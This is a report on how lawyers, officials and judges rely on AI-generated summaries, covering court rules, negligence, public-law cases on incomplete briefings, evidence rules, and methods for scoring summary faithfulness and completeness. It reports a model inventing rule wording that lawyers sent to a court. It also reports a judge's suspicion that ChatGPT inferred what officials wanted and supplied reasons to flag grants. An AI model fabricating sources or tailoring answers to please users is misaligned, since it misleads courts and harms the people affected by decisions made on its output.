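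Mullen could not find the words anywhere in the rules and asked the firm to explain. Lawyer A went back to the program and this time pasted in the whole of rule 12.37. With the actual text available, the program correctly reported that the wording was not in it, and drafted a letter withdrawing the wording. But Lawyer A wanted the letter to explain why the firm had cited paragraph (5), and told Poulton that the text had been a summary. Poulton, who still did not know about the AI, replied that the letter should then describe "a summary conclusion drawn from X Y and Z". Lawyer A pasted her message into the program, which supplied provisions for X, Y and Z. The resulting letter to the court described the wording as a "summary conclusion" that was not intended as a quotation.

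Mullen could not accept this explanation. The first letter had cited a particular paragraph, claimed that it contained an express power and set out its text in the style of a rule, including the phrase "in an order made under this rule". The text would have been inaccurate even as a summary, because the real paragraph has nothing to do with release.

The program had no copy of the rule to condense, so the original mistake was not strictly a summarizing error. The case still matters for summaries because of what the judge expected from the people who passed the text on. Mullen made no final findings of fact, because there was no cross-examination and no statement from Lawyer A. On the evidence available, however, Poulton and Cottee should both have checked the text, and either would have found the error. Lawyer A's supervisors should also have made it clear that a junior must check every reference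 an AI program gives, and must be open about using AI and about whether anyone has checked the output.

Mullen stressed that nobody opposes applications of this kind, so once the letter had left the firm, only the judge could catch the error. Pinsent Masons already had a policy that a qualified person must check the accuracy and completeness of all client work produced with AI. The policy did not prevent the error because the checkers did not know that AI had been involved and each trusted someone else's work. Legal Futures' *Why law firms are getting AI supervision wrong* (2026) argues that the profession has misunderstood what language-model output is in its response to such failures, and needs to change its culture.

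The judge accepted that Poulton and Cottee had not meant to mislead the court, and decided that taking contempt proceedings further against Lawyer A would be disproportionate. The published judgment serves as a public admonishment of the firm and the two named solicitors. Pinsent Masons referred itself to the SRA and agreed to pay the extra costs of its clients, who had moved to another firm. It apologized unreservedly and promised stronger oversight in a statement printed in The Global Legal Post's *Judge admonishes Pinsent Masons over misleading letters drafted by junior lawyer*. The SRA confirmed that it was looking into the matter, according to City AM's *Pinsent Masons is not the only City law firm*. Mullen thought that a frank explanation and apology after the first letter might have ended the matter, apart from the costs.

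### Court rules on summarizing, disclosure and certification

Some courts expressly allow lawyers to use language models to summarize documents. The Supreme Court of New South Wales does so in practice note SC Gen 23, which several other courts in the state have adopted. The Land and Environment Court's version, the NSW Department of Communities and Justice's *Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence (Gen AI)* (2025), permits "the summarising or review of documents and transcripts". The District Court of NSW's *Gen AI Practice Note* uses the same words.

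Under the practice note, a barrister may use a model to summarize a long transcript while preparing for a hearing, but not to generate an affidavit, rephrase a witness's written evidence or produce material for cross-examination. Affidavits must include a statement that nobody used generative AI to produce their content. Before using a tool on documents obtained under subpoena, a lawyer must be satisfied that it keeps them confidential and does not use them for training.

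A lawyer who prepares written submissions with generative AI must confirm in the submissions that every legal citation exists, is accurate and is relevant, and must make a similar confirmation for references to evidence, including transcripts. The lawyer must not rely on a generative AI tool alone for these checks, so approval from an LLM judge is not enough.

These checks detect unsupported statements better than they detect omissions. A submission that cites a witness's identification of a van would pass them even if it left out that the witness later withdrew it.

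The New South Wales rules may change. Chief Justice Bell invited comments on the practice note by mid-December 2025 (*Statement regarding use of Gen AI*, 2025). The note was still under review on June 9, 2026, according to *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a list of Australian court guidance from the UNSW Centre for the Future of the Legal Profession.

The New York Unified Court System's *Effective June 1, 2026, The New York State Unified Court System* (2026) announced Part 161, a rule that lets lawyers prepare court papers with AI without disclosing it. Lawyers must review each paper carefully and, as LexBlog's *NY New Rules Artificial Intelligence and the Law* (2026) explains, independently verify that it contains no invented cases, statutes or other false information. A guide for attorneys followed in October and, according to The Professions Cloud's *New York Courts' AI Guide for Attorneys*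 (2026), also tells them to document their checks.

Greenberg Traurig's *Navigating AI Disclosure Rules in New York Courts* (2025) describes the requirements that individual New York judges set before the statewide rule. Some judges required lawyers to disclose that they had used AI in a filing, while others required them to certify that someone had independently reviewed any AI-generated document.

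Disclosing AI use prompts the judge and the other side to look more closely, but does not show whether anyone checked the work. Certification makes a lawyer answerable for the check. Neither would necessarily have prevented the first letter in *Cork v Smith*, because Poulton and Cottee could have declared in good faith that, as far as they knew, nobody had used AI.

Australian courts have also made the penalties more explicit. The Supreme Court of Victoria warns of costs orders for inaccurate documents and sanctions for relying on unverified AI output, according to Australasian Lawyer's *Victoria Supreme Court issues practice note and judicial guidelines on AI use*. Carolino (2026) reports in *Tasmania Supreme Court releases guidelines for generative AI use* that lawyers who break the Tasmanian court's guidelines may face disciplinary proceedings or have to pay costs personally.

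### Negligence claims over a faulty summary

Court rules do little to help a client whose contracts never come before a judge. A client who loses money because a lawyer relied on a faulty summary would probably sue for professional negligence. In England the client would have to show that the lawyer owed them a duty of care, fell below the standard of a reasonably competent lawyer and so caused the loss.

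Suppose the shop tenant's solicitor relies on a summary that leaves out the vacant possession condition. The tenant leaves a subtenant in the shop, so it fails to end the lease and owes £40,000 a year in rent for the remaining seven years. That comes to £280,000, less whatever the tenant can recover by letting the shop or transferring the lease. The solicitor clearly owed the tenant a duty of care, but the tenant would also have to show that, with correct advice, it would have removed the subtenant in time. Otherwise, the faulty summary did not cause the loss.

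The main dispute would probably be about the standard of care. An error in the summary does not prove negligence, because a careful lawyer can make a mistake. But if a client asks specifically about leaving early, a solicitor who never read the break clause would find that choice very hard to defend. The lawyer with 500 supply contracts has a better argument, especially if the client agreed to a cheaper review in which nobody would read most of the contracts.

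Professional guidance would influence the outcome of a negligence claim but not settle it. An American lawyer could cite the ABA's Opinion 512 to show that testing a tool on a subset of documents can be competent practice, but would still have to show that the particular test was adequate. Under the ABA's model rules, breaking a rule does not alone give a client a claim, although a court may treat it as evidence of negligence.

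Following common practice isn't a complete defense either. In *Edward Wong Finance v Johnson Stokes & Master* (1984), the Privy Council found a Hong Kong law firm negligent for completing a property transaction in the way standard among local solicitors, because the method carried an obvious risk that the firm could easily have avoided. A court might take the same view of a firm that left contracts unread when a simple word search would have found the crucial clause.

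Gatehouse Chambers, a group of London barristers, argues in *The Ghost in the Machine* that a partner who fails to verify a junior's AI-generated submission almost certainly falls below the required standard. It expects more claims to allege failures in supervising technology, as well as mistakes of law.

It is unclear whether any court has yet decided a negligence claim over an AI summary. *Ayinde* and *Cork v Smith* both concerned lawyers' duties to the court, and the client's loss in *Cork v Smith* was small. Lawyers therefore have to work out how much checking would protect them from such a claim largely by analogy with older principles.

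### Whether lawyers have to check everything

A lawyer who must confirm every statement in a summary and look for omissions has to read the whole source, so the summary seems to save no time. If 500 contracts take half an hour each to read, reading them all takes 250 hours, whether or not a model has summarized them. Some official language supports requiring a full check. For instance, the SRA's notice, in which it interprets *Ayinde*, describes the case as a reminder that lawyers must verify all content in legal submissions.

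However, that duty covers what the lawyer puts before the court, which is usually a small part of the material. If a submission relies on 15 passages from a 3,000-page transcript, the lawyer has to read those passages and enough of the surrounding testimony to understand them. A summary can still make the passages much faster to find. The lawyer may miss a later retraction, but could reduce that risk by searching the transcript for other mentions of the same subject.

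For work that does not go to court, the ABA and the SRA let the amount of checking vary. The lawyers in the company purchase might read the 30 most valuable contracts in full, check the termination and change-of-control clauses in the next 100, and test a sample of the remaining 370. That would take far less than 250 hours and focus the effort where an error would probably do the most harm.

This plan can fail because lawyers often learn what is at stake from the summary itself. A small supply contract may look unimportant even though it lets the only supplier of an essential part end the contract if the company changes owners. If the summary omits that clause, the contract will probably stay in the group that gets the least checking. Lawyers can reduce this risk by sorting the contracts with information from other sources, such as payment records, the target company's list of critical suppliers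 or a search of the contracts for "change of control".

Varying the duty with the stakes is therefore a good answer to the objection, but lawyers still have to decide how many material errors they can accept among the 370 contracts, and then find out whether the tool stays within that limit. Neither the ABA nor the SRA has suggested a figure.

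## When officials and courts decide on the basis of a summary

Ministers and senior officials have long had too many decisions to make to read every file in full, so their staff summarise the files for them. For almost a century, people on the losing side have argued in court that such decisions are unlawful because the person responsible never read the evidence. The resulting case law deals with omissions more precisely than the professional guidance for lawyers does.

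### The duty to consider the evidence

In the 1930s the US Secretary of Agriculture set the maximum rates that agents could charge for selling livestock at the Kansas City Stock Yards. The statute entitled the agents to a "full hearing". According to LexPlug's case brief *Morgan v. United States*, a department examiner took extensive testimony, but the agents complained that the Secretary had issued his order without hearing or reading any of it.

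In *Morgan v. United States* (1936), Chief Justice Hughes wrote for the U.S. Supreme Court that "the one who decides must hear". The official who made the decision, in this case the Secretary of Agriculture, had to consider and appraise the evidence that justified it, but did not have to sit through the testimony. An examiner could take the evidence, and competent subordinates could sift and analyze it.

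That duty proved hard to enforce. When the case went back for trial, the Secretary testified that he had read parts of the more than 10,000-page record to get the gist, and had otherwise relied on the written arguments and talks with his staff. In *Morgan v. United States* (1938), the U.S. Supreme Court declared the order void for lack of a full hearing, mainly because the agents had no proper chance to learn and answer the government's case. The Court declined to examine how much the Secretary had read. In 1941, later in the same litigation, it added that nobody should have questioned him about it. American courts still seldom allow such questions without strong evidence of bad faith, so an official who reads only a poor summary may breach the duty without anyone being able to prove it.

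### When the summary leaves something out

Australian and English courts have looked more closely at what the summary contained. *Minister for Aboriginal Affairs v Peko-Wallsend Ltd* (1986) arose from an Aboriginal land claim in a uranium-rich part of the Northern Territory. A commissioner recommended granting the land without knowing exactly where a mining company's large deposit lay. The company wrote to the government with corrections, but officials later prepared a brief for a new minister that did not mention its letters, and the minister approved the grant.

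The High Court of Australia held the decision invalid. It accepted that a minister cannot read everything and may rely on a departmental summary, which may omit trivial facts. But a decision is invalid if the minister relies entirely on a summary that omits a material fact, the law obliges the minister to consider that fact, and it is not "insignificant or insubstantial", as Chief Justice Gibbs put it in *Peko-Wallsend*. This applies whether the officials left the fact out by mistake or on purpose.

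In *National Association of Health Stores v Department of Health* (2005), the English Court of Appeal considered a government ban on the herbal product kava-kava. The minister had not known about some of the research on it. Lord Justice Sedley rejected the idea that a minister need not know the facts as long as the officials do, because it would "covertly transmute the adviser into the decision-maker". The court still upheld the ban because the law did not oblige the minister to consider that research.

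Mr Justice Holgate restated the English test for omissions from a minister's briefing in *Friends of the Earth, ClientEarth, Good Law Project v Secretary of State* (2022). An omission makes the decision unlawful if the missing matter was significant and the minister was legally obliged to consider it. That obligation exists if the legislation imposes it, expressly or by implication, or if the matter was so "obviously material" that ignoring it was irrational.

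The facts of that case could easily recur with a summary written by a language model. The government had to adopt policies that would keep the UK within its carbon budgets, which are legal limits on emissions over five-year periods. Officials told the minister that the policies they could quantify would deliver 95% of the cuts needed for the sixth budget. They had based that figure on estimates of what individual policies would contribute, but they did not give the minister those estimates, even in summary. The 95% figure also depended on every quantified policy being "delivered in full".

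Nobody showed that the 95% figure was wrong, but without the breakdown the minister could not judge whether the strategy depended too heavily on a few uncertain policies. Holgate held that the missing numbers were legally essential. The briefing kept an accurate headline figure but left out the details needed to judge how far to trust it, much as the models did when they summarized company filings.

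### Deciding on a summary alone

In *Minister for Immigration, Citizenship and Multicultural Affairs v McQueen* (2024), the High Court of Australia considered the case of a minister who had read only a summary and draft reasons. Joseph McQueen, an American living in Australia, had lost his visa because he failed a character test, and he asked the government to restore it. He and his supporters sent 213 pages of material, including a handwritten statement, letters from his partner and children, and a parole board's finding that he would not present an unacceptable risk to the community.

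The minister read a 13-page departmental summary and 15 pages of draft reasons, then refused McQueen's request. The evidence of his decision was a photograph of a ring binder on someone's lap in a car, open at the page he had signed. The reasons he signed stated that he had considered McQueen's documents, but the courts found that he had not opened them.

Two lower courts ruled for McQueen. They thought a minister who chose to decide personally had to read the representations themselves, partly because a plea in someone's own handwriting may make a different impression from an official's paraphrase. The High Court unanimously disagreed, holding that the minister could read only the summary if it was accurate and gave a full account of the essential content. Differences in tone, emphasis or handwriting were not enough to make the decision unlawful, and McQueen had not identified anything that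 the summary misstated or left out.

The judges recognized that Parliament can require a minister to read particular documents, and that a summary may be unsuitable for an argument that would lose its force in paraphrase or for representations that include photographs. Outside these cases, a decision-maker in Australia can lawfully rely on a summary instead of the source, even when the decision may separate a man from his family.

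### Whether these tests suit a model's summary

The rule about omissions extends easily to summaries written by a language model, because it depends on what the decision-maker knew and not on who wrote the summary. If a model's summary of an objector's letter leaves out a significant fact that the minister must consider, the decision is as unlawful as if a civil servant had left it out.

The permission to rely on a summary is less certain to extend to one written by a language model. In *McQueen* the High Court based that permission on the relationship between ministers and their departments, whose collective knowledge and expertise the law treats as the minister's own. A language model holds no office and has no such relationship with the minister. A government would probably answer that officials chose the tool and remain responsible for its output, so the summary is still the department's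 work. That answer is persuasive if an official has compared the summary with the file, but much weaker if the summary went straight from the model to the minister.

An experienced official also knows which facts the statute requires the decision-maker to consider, whereas a model told only to summarize may treat them as minor details. The estimates for individual policies in the climate case are the kind of material that a short summary drops. A department could reduce this risk by listing the compulsory considerations in the prompt and requiring an entry for each, though the model could still get an entry wrong.

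Unsupported statements come under a separate rule in England. Since *E v Secretary of State for the Home Department* (2004), a court can set aside a decision based on a mistake of fact if the mistake caused unfairness. The true fact must be uncontentious and objectively verifiable, the person affected must not have been responsible for the mistake, and the mistake must have played a material part in the decision-maker's reasoning. An invented conviction in a summary of someone's file could well meet these conditions, but a misleading description of their demeanor probably would not, because nobody could objectively verify what their demeanor was.

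These rules also leave some errors that are material in this report's sense without a legal remedy. If the summary of McQueen's file had omitted the parole board's finding, it would have left out something that might well have changed the minister's mind. But the High Court treated only the representations as a whole as a compulsory consideration, and remarked that omitting a particular one would not necessarily have made the decision unlawful. A department that aims only to avoid losing in court could therefore accept more errors than sound decisions allow.

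Courts examine one decision at a time, and only if someone complains. Suppose a department decides 10,000 cases on summaries, and 1% of the summaries omit a fact that the law required it to consider. The department has made 100 unlawful decisions, but if five of the people affected find out and sue, the courts will correct only those five. Under *McQueen*, the challenger must identify what the summary got wrong, which is impossible without seeing it. *The Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools by Government*, written by lawyers advising the Open Rights Group, argues for this reason that asylum applicants are entitled to see AI summaries of their interviews.

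### The canceled humanities grants

The litigation over US humanities grants shows in unusual detail how officials came to act on a model's very short summaries. In April 2025 the government canceled more than 1,400 grants, worth over $100 million, from the National Endowment for the Humanities, an agency that funds research and public projects. In *American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities*, McMahon (2026) reconstructed how the government chose which grants to cancel.

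The agency's staff first rated grants by how closely they related to diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) and other subjects that President Trump had ordered agencies to stop funding. Two employees of DOGE, the body behind the review of veterans' contracts, then took over. One of them, Justin Fox, wanted more grants to terminate and turned to those the staff had marked as not applicable. He gave ChatGPT the short description of each grant from the staff's spreadsheet and asked, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" The whole answer, a yes or no followed by an explanation, had to be fewer than 120 characters.

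Fox did not define DEI and did not know how ChatGPT interpreted the term. Neither he nor his colleague Nate Cavanaugh read any of the grant applications. Each application had therefore been reduced to a spreadsheet entry and then to a single line before anyone decided on it.

Some of the lines made little sense. One project studied how the plastics industry had persuaded American cities to change their building codes. ChatGPT answered yes, explained that the industry had influenced municipal officials, and added the hashtag "#DEI". Another project was to digitize a medical history library's flap books, which have parts that the reader lifts. ChatGPT described this as promoting "inclusivity in digitization efforts".

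McMahon suspected that ChatGPT had inferred what its users wanted and supplied reasons to satisfy them. The wording of the question may explain just as much of the result. Almost any project about people relates in some way to diversity, and the words "at all" made a yes likely on even the slightest connection. A better model given the same question and spreadsheet entry might have flagged many of the same grants.

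The agency's acting chairman, Michael McDonald, received the lists with ChatGPT's explanations but did not know where they had come from. He noticed that some of the explanations failed to identify any link to DEI, and emailed DOGE to ask that it spare those grants, while acknowledging that the decision was DOGE's. Fox and Cavanaugh rejected his request, and DOGE sent out termination letters with McDonald's name typed at the bottom. A human reader had caught errors in the summaries but had no power to act on them.

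McMahon ruled that the terminations violated the First Amendment and the constitutional guarantee of equal protection, and that DOGE had no statutory authority to make them. On May 7, 2026, she permanently barred the government from enforcing them, according to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities*. The same objections would have applied if a person had written every explanation, so the ruling does not establish how accurate a model's summary must be.

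The case does show how hard it can be to discover that officials used a language model. The government first gave the court 27 documents as the complete record of its decision, and none mentioned AI. The use of ChatGPT emerged only after McMahon ordered a fuller search, which produced about 3,700 more documents and led to sworn testimony. Few people who lose a grant or a permit could afford litigation on that scale.

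### Headnotes and the authority of a judgment

Courts are much stricter about summaries of their own decisions. Published American judgments often begin with a headnote or syllabus, a short statement of what the court decided. In *United States v. Detroit Timber & Lumber Co.* (1906), one side relied on the headnote to an earlier Supreme Court case. The Court replied that a headnote is the work of the reporter, the official who publishes the decisions, and gives only the reporter's understanding of them. Here the reporter had also misinterpreted the scope of the earlier decision. The Supreme Court still prints a notice above each syllabus, citing *Detroit Timber*, that the syllabus is not part of the opinion.

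A minister can rely on an accurate summary of a file, but a lawyer cannot cite even a perfect headnote as the law. A good paraphrase can preserve the substance of the facts and arguments that make up most of a file. In a judgment, however, the court's own wording determines what later courts must follow, so replacing "may" with "should" could change the rule. A language model's summary of a judgment has no more authority than a headnote, and usually no skilled reporter has checked it, so lawyers can use it only for orientation.

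### Guidance to judges

Judges also have to get through long files, and official guidance differs on how far a model may help. The guidance for England and Wales lists summarizing as a potentially useful task, but tells judges to take care that a summary is accurate, as they would with any other summary. Judges are personally responsible for what they issue in their names, but they do not generally have to disclose the preparatory work behind a judgment.

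In *VP Evans v HMRC* (2025), a tax case, the tribunal judge Christopher McNall disclosed that he had used Microsoft's Copilot Chat to summarize the papers when deciding whether one side should hand over certain documents. He said he treated the summaries as a first draft, satisfied himself that they were accurate, and did not use AI for legal research. He considered the task suitable because he was deciding a narrow procedural point on written submissions, without hearing witnesses or judging anyone's honesty. The parties therefore know what he did and can look for mistakes in his account of their arguments, but he did not explain how he checked the summaries or say whether he found any errors in them.

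New South Wales is more restrictive. Under guidelines its Supreme Court issued in November 2024, judges should not use generative AI to formulate their reasons, or to assess or analyze evidence before giving judgment. Having a model summarize the testimony for a judge preparing a judgment would probably break that rule. A barrister in the same case may use a model to summarize the same transcript. The distinction is reasonable because opposing counsel can challenge a barrister's account of the evidence, but nobody else sees a judge's working notes.

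In July 2025, the administrative office of the US federal courts circulated interim guidance that permits judges and their staff to experiment with AI, but cautions them against delegating core judicial functions and advises them to verify the output. That same month, Judge Henry Wingate of Mississippi had to withdraw an order blocking a state law on diversity programs. The order named parties who were not in the case and misquoted the law. Wingate later told the chairman of the Senate Judiciary Committee that a law clerk had used the AI tool Perplexity to synthesize information from the court's docket, and that the draft had gone out before the usual checks. The parties spotted the errors because the order was public and they knew the case, but they could not have checked a summary that stayed in the judge's chambers.

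### The European Union's AI Act

The European Union regulates the tools as well as the people who use them. Its AI Act includes a list of high-risk uses, which covers systems intended to help a judicial authority research and interpret facts and law, or apply the law to a set of facts. Providers of high-risk systems must manage risks, keep technical documentation and design for human oversight, among other duties. These duties were due to apply from August 2, 2026, but amendments adopted that year postponed them to December 2, 2027, for all uses on that list.

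A tool that summarizes case files for judges seems to fit the definition, since it helps them research the facts. However, the Act exempts a listed system that poses no significant risk of harm, and a system can qualify by performing only a preparatory task. The recitals, which explain the Act's purpose, give indexing, searching, text processing and the translation of initial documents as examples. The stated reason is that such systems have very little potential impact on the assessment that follows. The exemption does not cover systems that profile individuals.

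Whether a summarizing tool qualifies for the exemption should therefore depend on how judges are meant to use it. A tool that helps judges find their way around the file is plausibly preparatory, but one that they use instead of the file can easily influence the outcome and should not be exempt. The provider, however, makes this assessment before putting the tool on the market, based on the use it intends. A court may buy the tool as a reading aid, and busy judges may then start to read its summaries instead of the file. The provider has to document its assessment, and regulators can challenge it.

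A high-risk system must also achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy, and its instructions must state that level and how the provider measured it. The Act sets no figure. A provider could report only faithfulness, so a court buying the tool would also need to ask for a measure of completeness and for results on files similar to the court's own.

### A model's summary as evidence

A party to a lawsuit may also want the court to treat a model's summary as proof. In US federal courts, the most direct route is Rule 1006 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, which allows a summary to prove the content of writings, recordings or photographs that are too voluminous to examine conveniently in court. The underlying material must be admissible, and the other side must have a reasonable opportunity to examine or copy it.

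Suppose a supplier sues over 6,000 unpaid invoices and uses a model to draft a table of dates and amounts. The rule does not prohibit software from drafting the table, and an employee who has checked it against the invoices could testify to how it was made and confirm that it is accurate. The customer's lawyers would also have the invoices and a strong reason to look for missing payments. This is a safeguard against omissions that McQueen would have lacked if he had never seen the department's summary. English judges have a similar preference for originals. In *Health Stores*, the government described its advice to the minister without producing it, and the court said it would have required the briefing itself if the parties had not accepted the description.

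Rule 1006 is less suitable for a summary that draws conclusions. If a model is used to determine from 40,000 messages between traders whether the traders were coordinating prices, it is doing analysis that normally requires an expert, so Rule 702 applies. The party offering the expert must show that the testimony more likely than not rests on sufficient facts and on reliable methods, reliably applied to the case.

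A party might try to avoid this by submitting the model's report without any expert. Proposed Rule 707 is meant to prevent this by applying Rule 702's reliability requirements to machine-generated evidence offered without an expert, if those requirements would have applied to a human witness giving the same evidence. It would exempt simple scientific instruments. The federal judiciary published the proposal in August 2025, and public comment closed on February 16, 2026. The rule is not in force, and under the normal timetable it could not take effect before December 2027.

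Even if adopted, Rule 707 might not cover an ordinary summary, because a paralegal can testify to the contents of a stack of invoices without being an expert. A summary of a 3,000-page transcript is harder to classify, since choosing which testimony matters takes judgment. Where Rule 702 applies, judges usually consider the factors from *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), which include whether anyone has tested the method and its known or potential rate of error. A party relying on a model's summary would then need a measured failure rate and the rule for deciding what counted as a failure.

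## How the quality of a summary is scored

Stating a failure rate for a summarizing system requires a way to score its summaries. Researchers and vendors use about half a dozen methods, and each misses certain errors.

### Word overlap with a reference summary

The oldest automatic scores compare a summary with a reference, a summary of the same document written by a person. ROUGE, which dates from 2004, measures the fraction of the reference's words, or pairs of neighboring words, that also appear in the new summary.

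Suppose the reference for the lease has ten words: "The tenant may end the lease on 1 March 2028". A summary that replaces "tenant" with "landlord" shares nine of them and scores 0.9, although it gives the right to the wrong party. "The occupier can leave after three years" is correct but shares only the word "the", so it scores 0.1. Newer versions compare numerical representations of meaning instead of words. They score paraphrases more fairly, but "tenant" and "landlord" tend to have similar representations too.

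These scores also assume that the reference is right. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, checked 98 clinician-written notes of medical consultations against the transcripts. Every note had at least one material discrepancy. The notes came from two collections, which averaged about 11 and 7 discrepancies per note. Some of the missing facts may have been reasonable to leave out, since a good note is short, but a summary scored against these notes would have lost marks for including them.

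Word overlap is still used to score summaries. *Trustworthy Summarization via Uncertainty Quantification and Risk Awareness in Large Language Models* (Pan and Wu, 2025) proposed a summarizer for high-risk settings and compared it with others on news articles, using only ROUGE and two similar scores.

### Checking each statement against the source

An entailment check uses the source but needs no reference summary. A model trained on pairs of passages estimates whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. Typically, the software compares each summary sentence with every source sentence, keeps the best match for each summary sentence and averages the results into a consistency score.

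Checking one sentence at a time works poorly when the meaning depends on several passages. In the testimony about Mr. Hale's van, the witness's first sentence fully supports the summary, so the check may pass it even though the witness then withdrew the identification. The check may also reject the correct date of 1 March 2028, because that date follows only from clauses 1 and 14 of the lease together.

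Another method splits the summary into short claims and checks each one against the source. A person or a language model can do both steps. The score is:

> faithfulness = supported claims ÷ all claims in the summary

The score depends on how the marker splits the summary into claims. "The tenant may leave in June if it has paid the rent" could be split so that one claim is "The tenant may leave in June", which is unsupported without the condition. The formula also counts every claim equally, so a summary with 19 correct claims about the parties and the rent and one wrong break date scores 95%. Neither an entailment check nor a claim count detects omissions.

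### Lists of required facts

To measure completeness, the marker has to start from the source. An expert or a model lists the facts that a good summary must contain, gives each a weight for its importance, and checks whether the summary includes it. The *Gavel* study of long case files uses a checklist of this kind. The score is the weighted share of required facts that the summary contains:

> completeness = (*w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*x*ₙ) ÷ (*w*₁ + *w*₂ + … + *w*ₙ)

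Here *w* is the weight of a fact, and *x* is 1 if the summary contains the fact and 0 if it does not.

Suppose that a warehouse owner claims £400,000 from an insurer after a fire on 4 May. The file shows that the policy ended on 30 April because the owner had stopped paying for it, so the insurer owes nothing. A model gives the claims handler this summary:

> A fire on 4 May destroyed the stock in the owner's warehouse. An investigator traced the fire to an electrical fault. The owner had insured the stock against fire. The owner claims £400,000.

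The file supports all four claims, so faithfulness is 4 ÷ 4, or 100%. A handler who read only the summary would probably pay.

| Required fact | Weight | In the summary? |
|---|---|---|
| The fire destroyed the stock on 4 May | 1 | Yes |
| An electrical fault caused the fire | 1 | Yes |
| The owner had bought fire insurance for the stock | 1 | Yes |
| The owner claims £400,000 | 1 | Yes |
| The policy ended on 30 April | 6 | No |

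The summary's completeness score is 4 ÷ 10, or 40%. If the five facts had equal weights, it would be 4 ÷ 5, or 80%, and with 40 equally weighted facts, a summary that omitted only the deciding one would score 97.5%. An evaluator can avoid this dilution by failing any summary that omits a deciding fact, whatever its average score. Both weighting the facts and failing summaries this way require someone to know what the dispute is about. If the policy had still been in force but excluded electrical faults, the cause of the fire should get the weight of 6.

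An evaluator needs to score faithfulness as well as completeness, because checking a summary against a list of required facts does not reveal invented ones. If the summary added that the owner had a conviction for arson, completeness would still be 40%, but faithfulness would fall to 80%.

### Expert marking

An expert reads the source and the summary, grades the summary against written criteria, and usually lists its errors. Unlike the automatic scores, a lawyer can judge whether an error is material. But lawyers may miss errors, and expert marking is slow and expensive.

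Experts also need a clear definition of a serious error. Fox and colleagues had a physician, one of the study's authors, grade ten missing facts that their software had rated critical. In a quick pass without seeing the software's grades, the physician rated one of the ten critical. After reviewing the cases with more context, the physician rated six critical and all ten clinically material. A failure rate based on "critical" omissions could therefore differ severalfold between the two reviews. Legal markers would need written examples of material errors and enough time to understand the case.

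### Language models as judges

An LLM judge receives the source, the summary and a prompt with the criteria, and returns a verdict or a score, often with an explanation. It costs cents and can score thousands of summaries. Some designs, such as G-Eval, score several qualities separately, but each score is still a broad judgment of the whole summary.

Fox and colleagues tested whether such judges notice omissions, using clinical notes of the kind that "AI scribes" draft from recorded consultations. They made correct notes for 112 consultations by listing the facts in each transcript and repairing a reference note until it contained them. They then made 495 flawed copies with one error each, removing a fact from 293 and adding or altering something in the other 202.

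The researchers graded the 293 omissions as critical (151), supporting (103) or peripheral (39). They also recorded how much of each omitted fact remained in the note. Nothing remained in 150 copies, a fragment remained in 86, and the full fact still appeared elsewhere in 57. Attempts to remove every trace of a fact failed the researchers' checks 44% of the time. About a third of the facts in the correct notes appeared in more than one place.

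Eight simple judges covered every combination of three choices: whether the prompt asked about faithfulness alone or also about completeness, whether the answer was yes/no or a score out of 10, and whether the judge was asked once or eight times. All eight used the same GPT model, which was not allowed to reason before answering.

The judges ranked the correct version of a note above the flawed one for 79% to 94% of the additions and alterations, counting ties as half. For omissions the range was 50% to 63%, and guessing would give 50%. In practice a judge sees a single note and must decide whether to flag it without a correct version for comparison. The table shows how often the main designs flagged a note.

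| Judge | Flagged notes with an omission | Flagged correct notes |
|---|---|---|
| Best of the simple judges that gave scores | 8.3% | 6.5% |
| Production judge, told that omissions are not errors | 16.4% | 12.1% |
| Production judge, with that line deleted | 13.1% | 12.1% |
| Production judge, told to report omissions | 25.6% | 12.1% |
| Separate check of each listed fact | 24.6% | 2.7% |
| One prompt to list and check facts, with room to reason | 36.9% | 6.2% |

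The simple yes-or-no judges that considered completeness flagged more omissions, about 41%, but they also flagged 32% of the correct notes.

The three wordings in the table are versions of the prompt for a judge that the researchers use in production. The original prompt contained the line "omissions are NOT errors". Deleting that line did not help. Adding an explicit instruction to report omissions helped without increasing false alarms, but the judge still missed three quarters of the omissions. The researchers also tried software that repeatedly rewrites a prompt and keeps the versions that score best, but the improvements disappeared when they tested the best prompts on new consultations.

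Their explanation is that an omission gives the judge no text to look up, a difficulty that Karkehabadi and colleagues also noted.

### What restored detection

Detection improved when the researchers replaced the question "Is anything missing?" with specific questions such as "Does the note record the allergy?" One model first lists the facts in the transcript without access to the note. Another removes weak or duplicate entries and grades the severity of the rest. The judge then checks whether each of the roughly 38 remaining facts is in the note, and the system flags the note if any critical fact is absent. This caught 24.6% of all omissions and 39.7% of the critical ones.

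Much of the improvement came from judging each fact separately. On a smaller set of notes, the researchers gave an ordinary judge the list of facts but still asked for one overall score. The judge ranked the correct note above the flawed one 63% of the time, up from 57% without the list. A simpler version of the system that gave a separate verdict on each fact reached 79%.

The final rule also mattered, for the same reason as in the insurance example. Correct notes contained 95.3% of the listed facts on average, and notes with an omission contained 92.9%, so an average barely distinguishes them. Averaging the verdicts caught 7.6% of omissions at a false-alarm rate of 2.1%. Applying the rule about critical facts to the same verdicts caught 20.6% at the same false-alarm rate.

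The best result came from a single prompt, written by the rewriting software, that tells the model to list the facts and then check them. It worked well only once the model had room to reason. It caught 58.9% of critical omissions and cost about 5 cents per note, compared with 45 cents for the longer system. But it outputs only a score, so a reader has to search for the missing fact, which the longer system identifies.

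Neither method is good enough to replace a reader who has to find most omissions. When the note repeated the missing fact elsewhere, one method caught none of the 57 cases and the other caught four. The longer system's fact-by-fact score was also worse than all eight simple judges at detecting additions and alterations, so it would need a separate faithfulness check.

Performance also changed on real notes. Fox and colleagues ran both methods on 261 notes from commercial scribes, which an earlier audit had examined. The single prompt flagged 85.1% of the notes with a confirmed omission, but also 44.2% of those in which the audit had confirmed no error. Real notes leave out many small things, so a threshold set on nearly complete notes is too strict for them. With a new threshold, the prompt flagged 32.2% of the notes with a confirmed omission, at a false-alarm rate of 5.2%. A law firm therefore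 can't assume that a judge's published detection rate holds for its own documents.

### What carries over to legal text

Models also have trouble detecting omissions outside medicine. In an earlier test called AbsenceBench, models given an original document and an edited copy side by side were much worse at finding deletions than insertions. An LLM judge has the same problem when a legal summary drops a proviso.

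Repetition probably causes problems in legal text too. A summary of the lease might drop the vacant possession condition from its section on ending the lease but mention vacant possession under "Condition of the premises". A checker that searches for the fact would pass the summary, even though it would mislead a tenant who read only the section on ending the lease.

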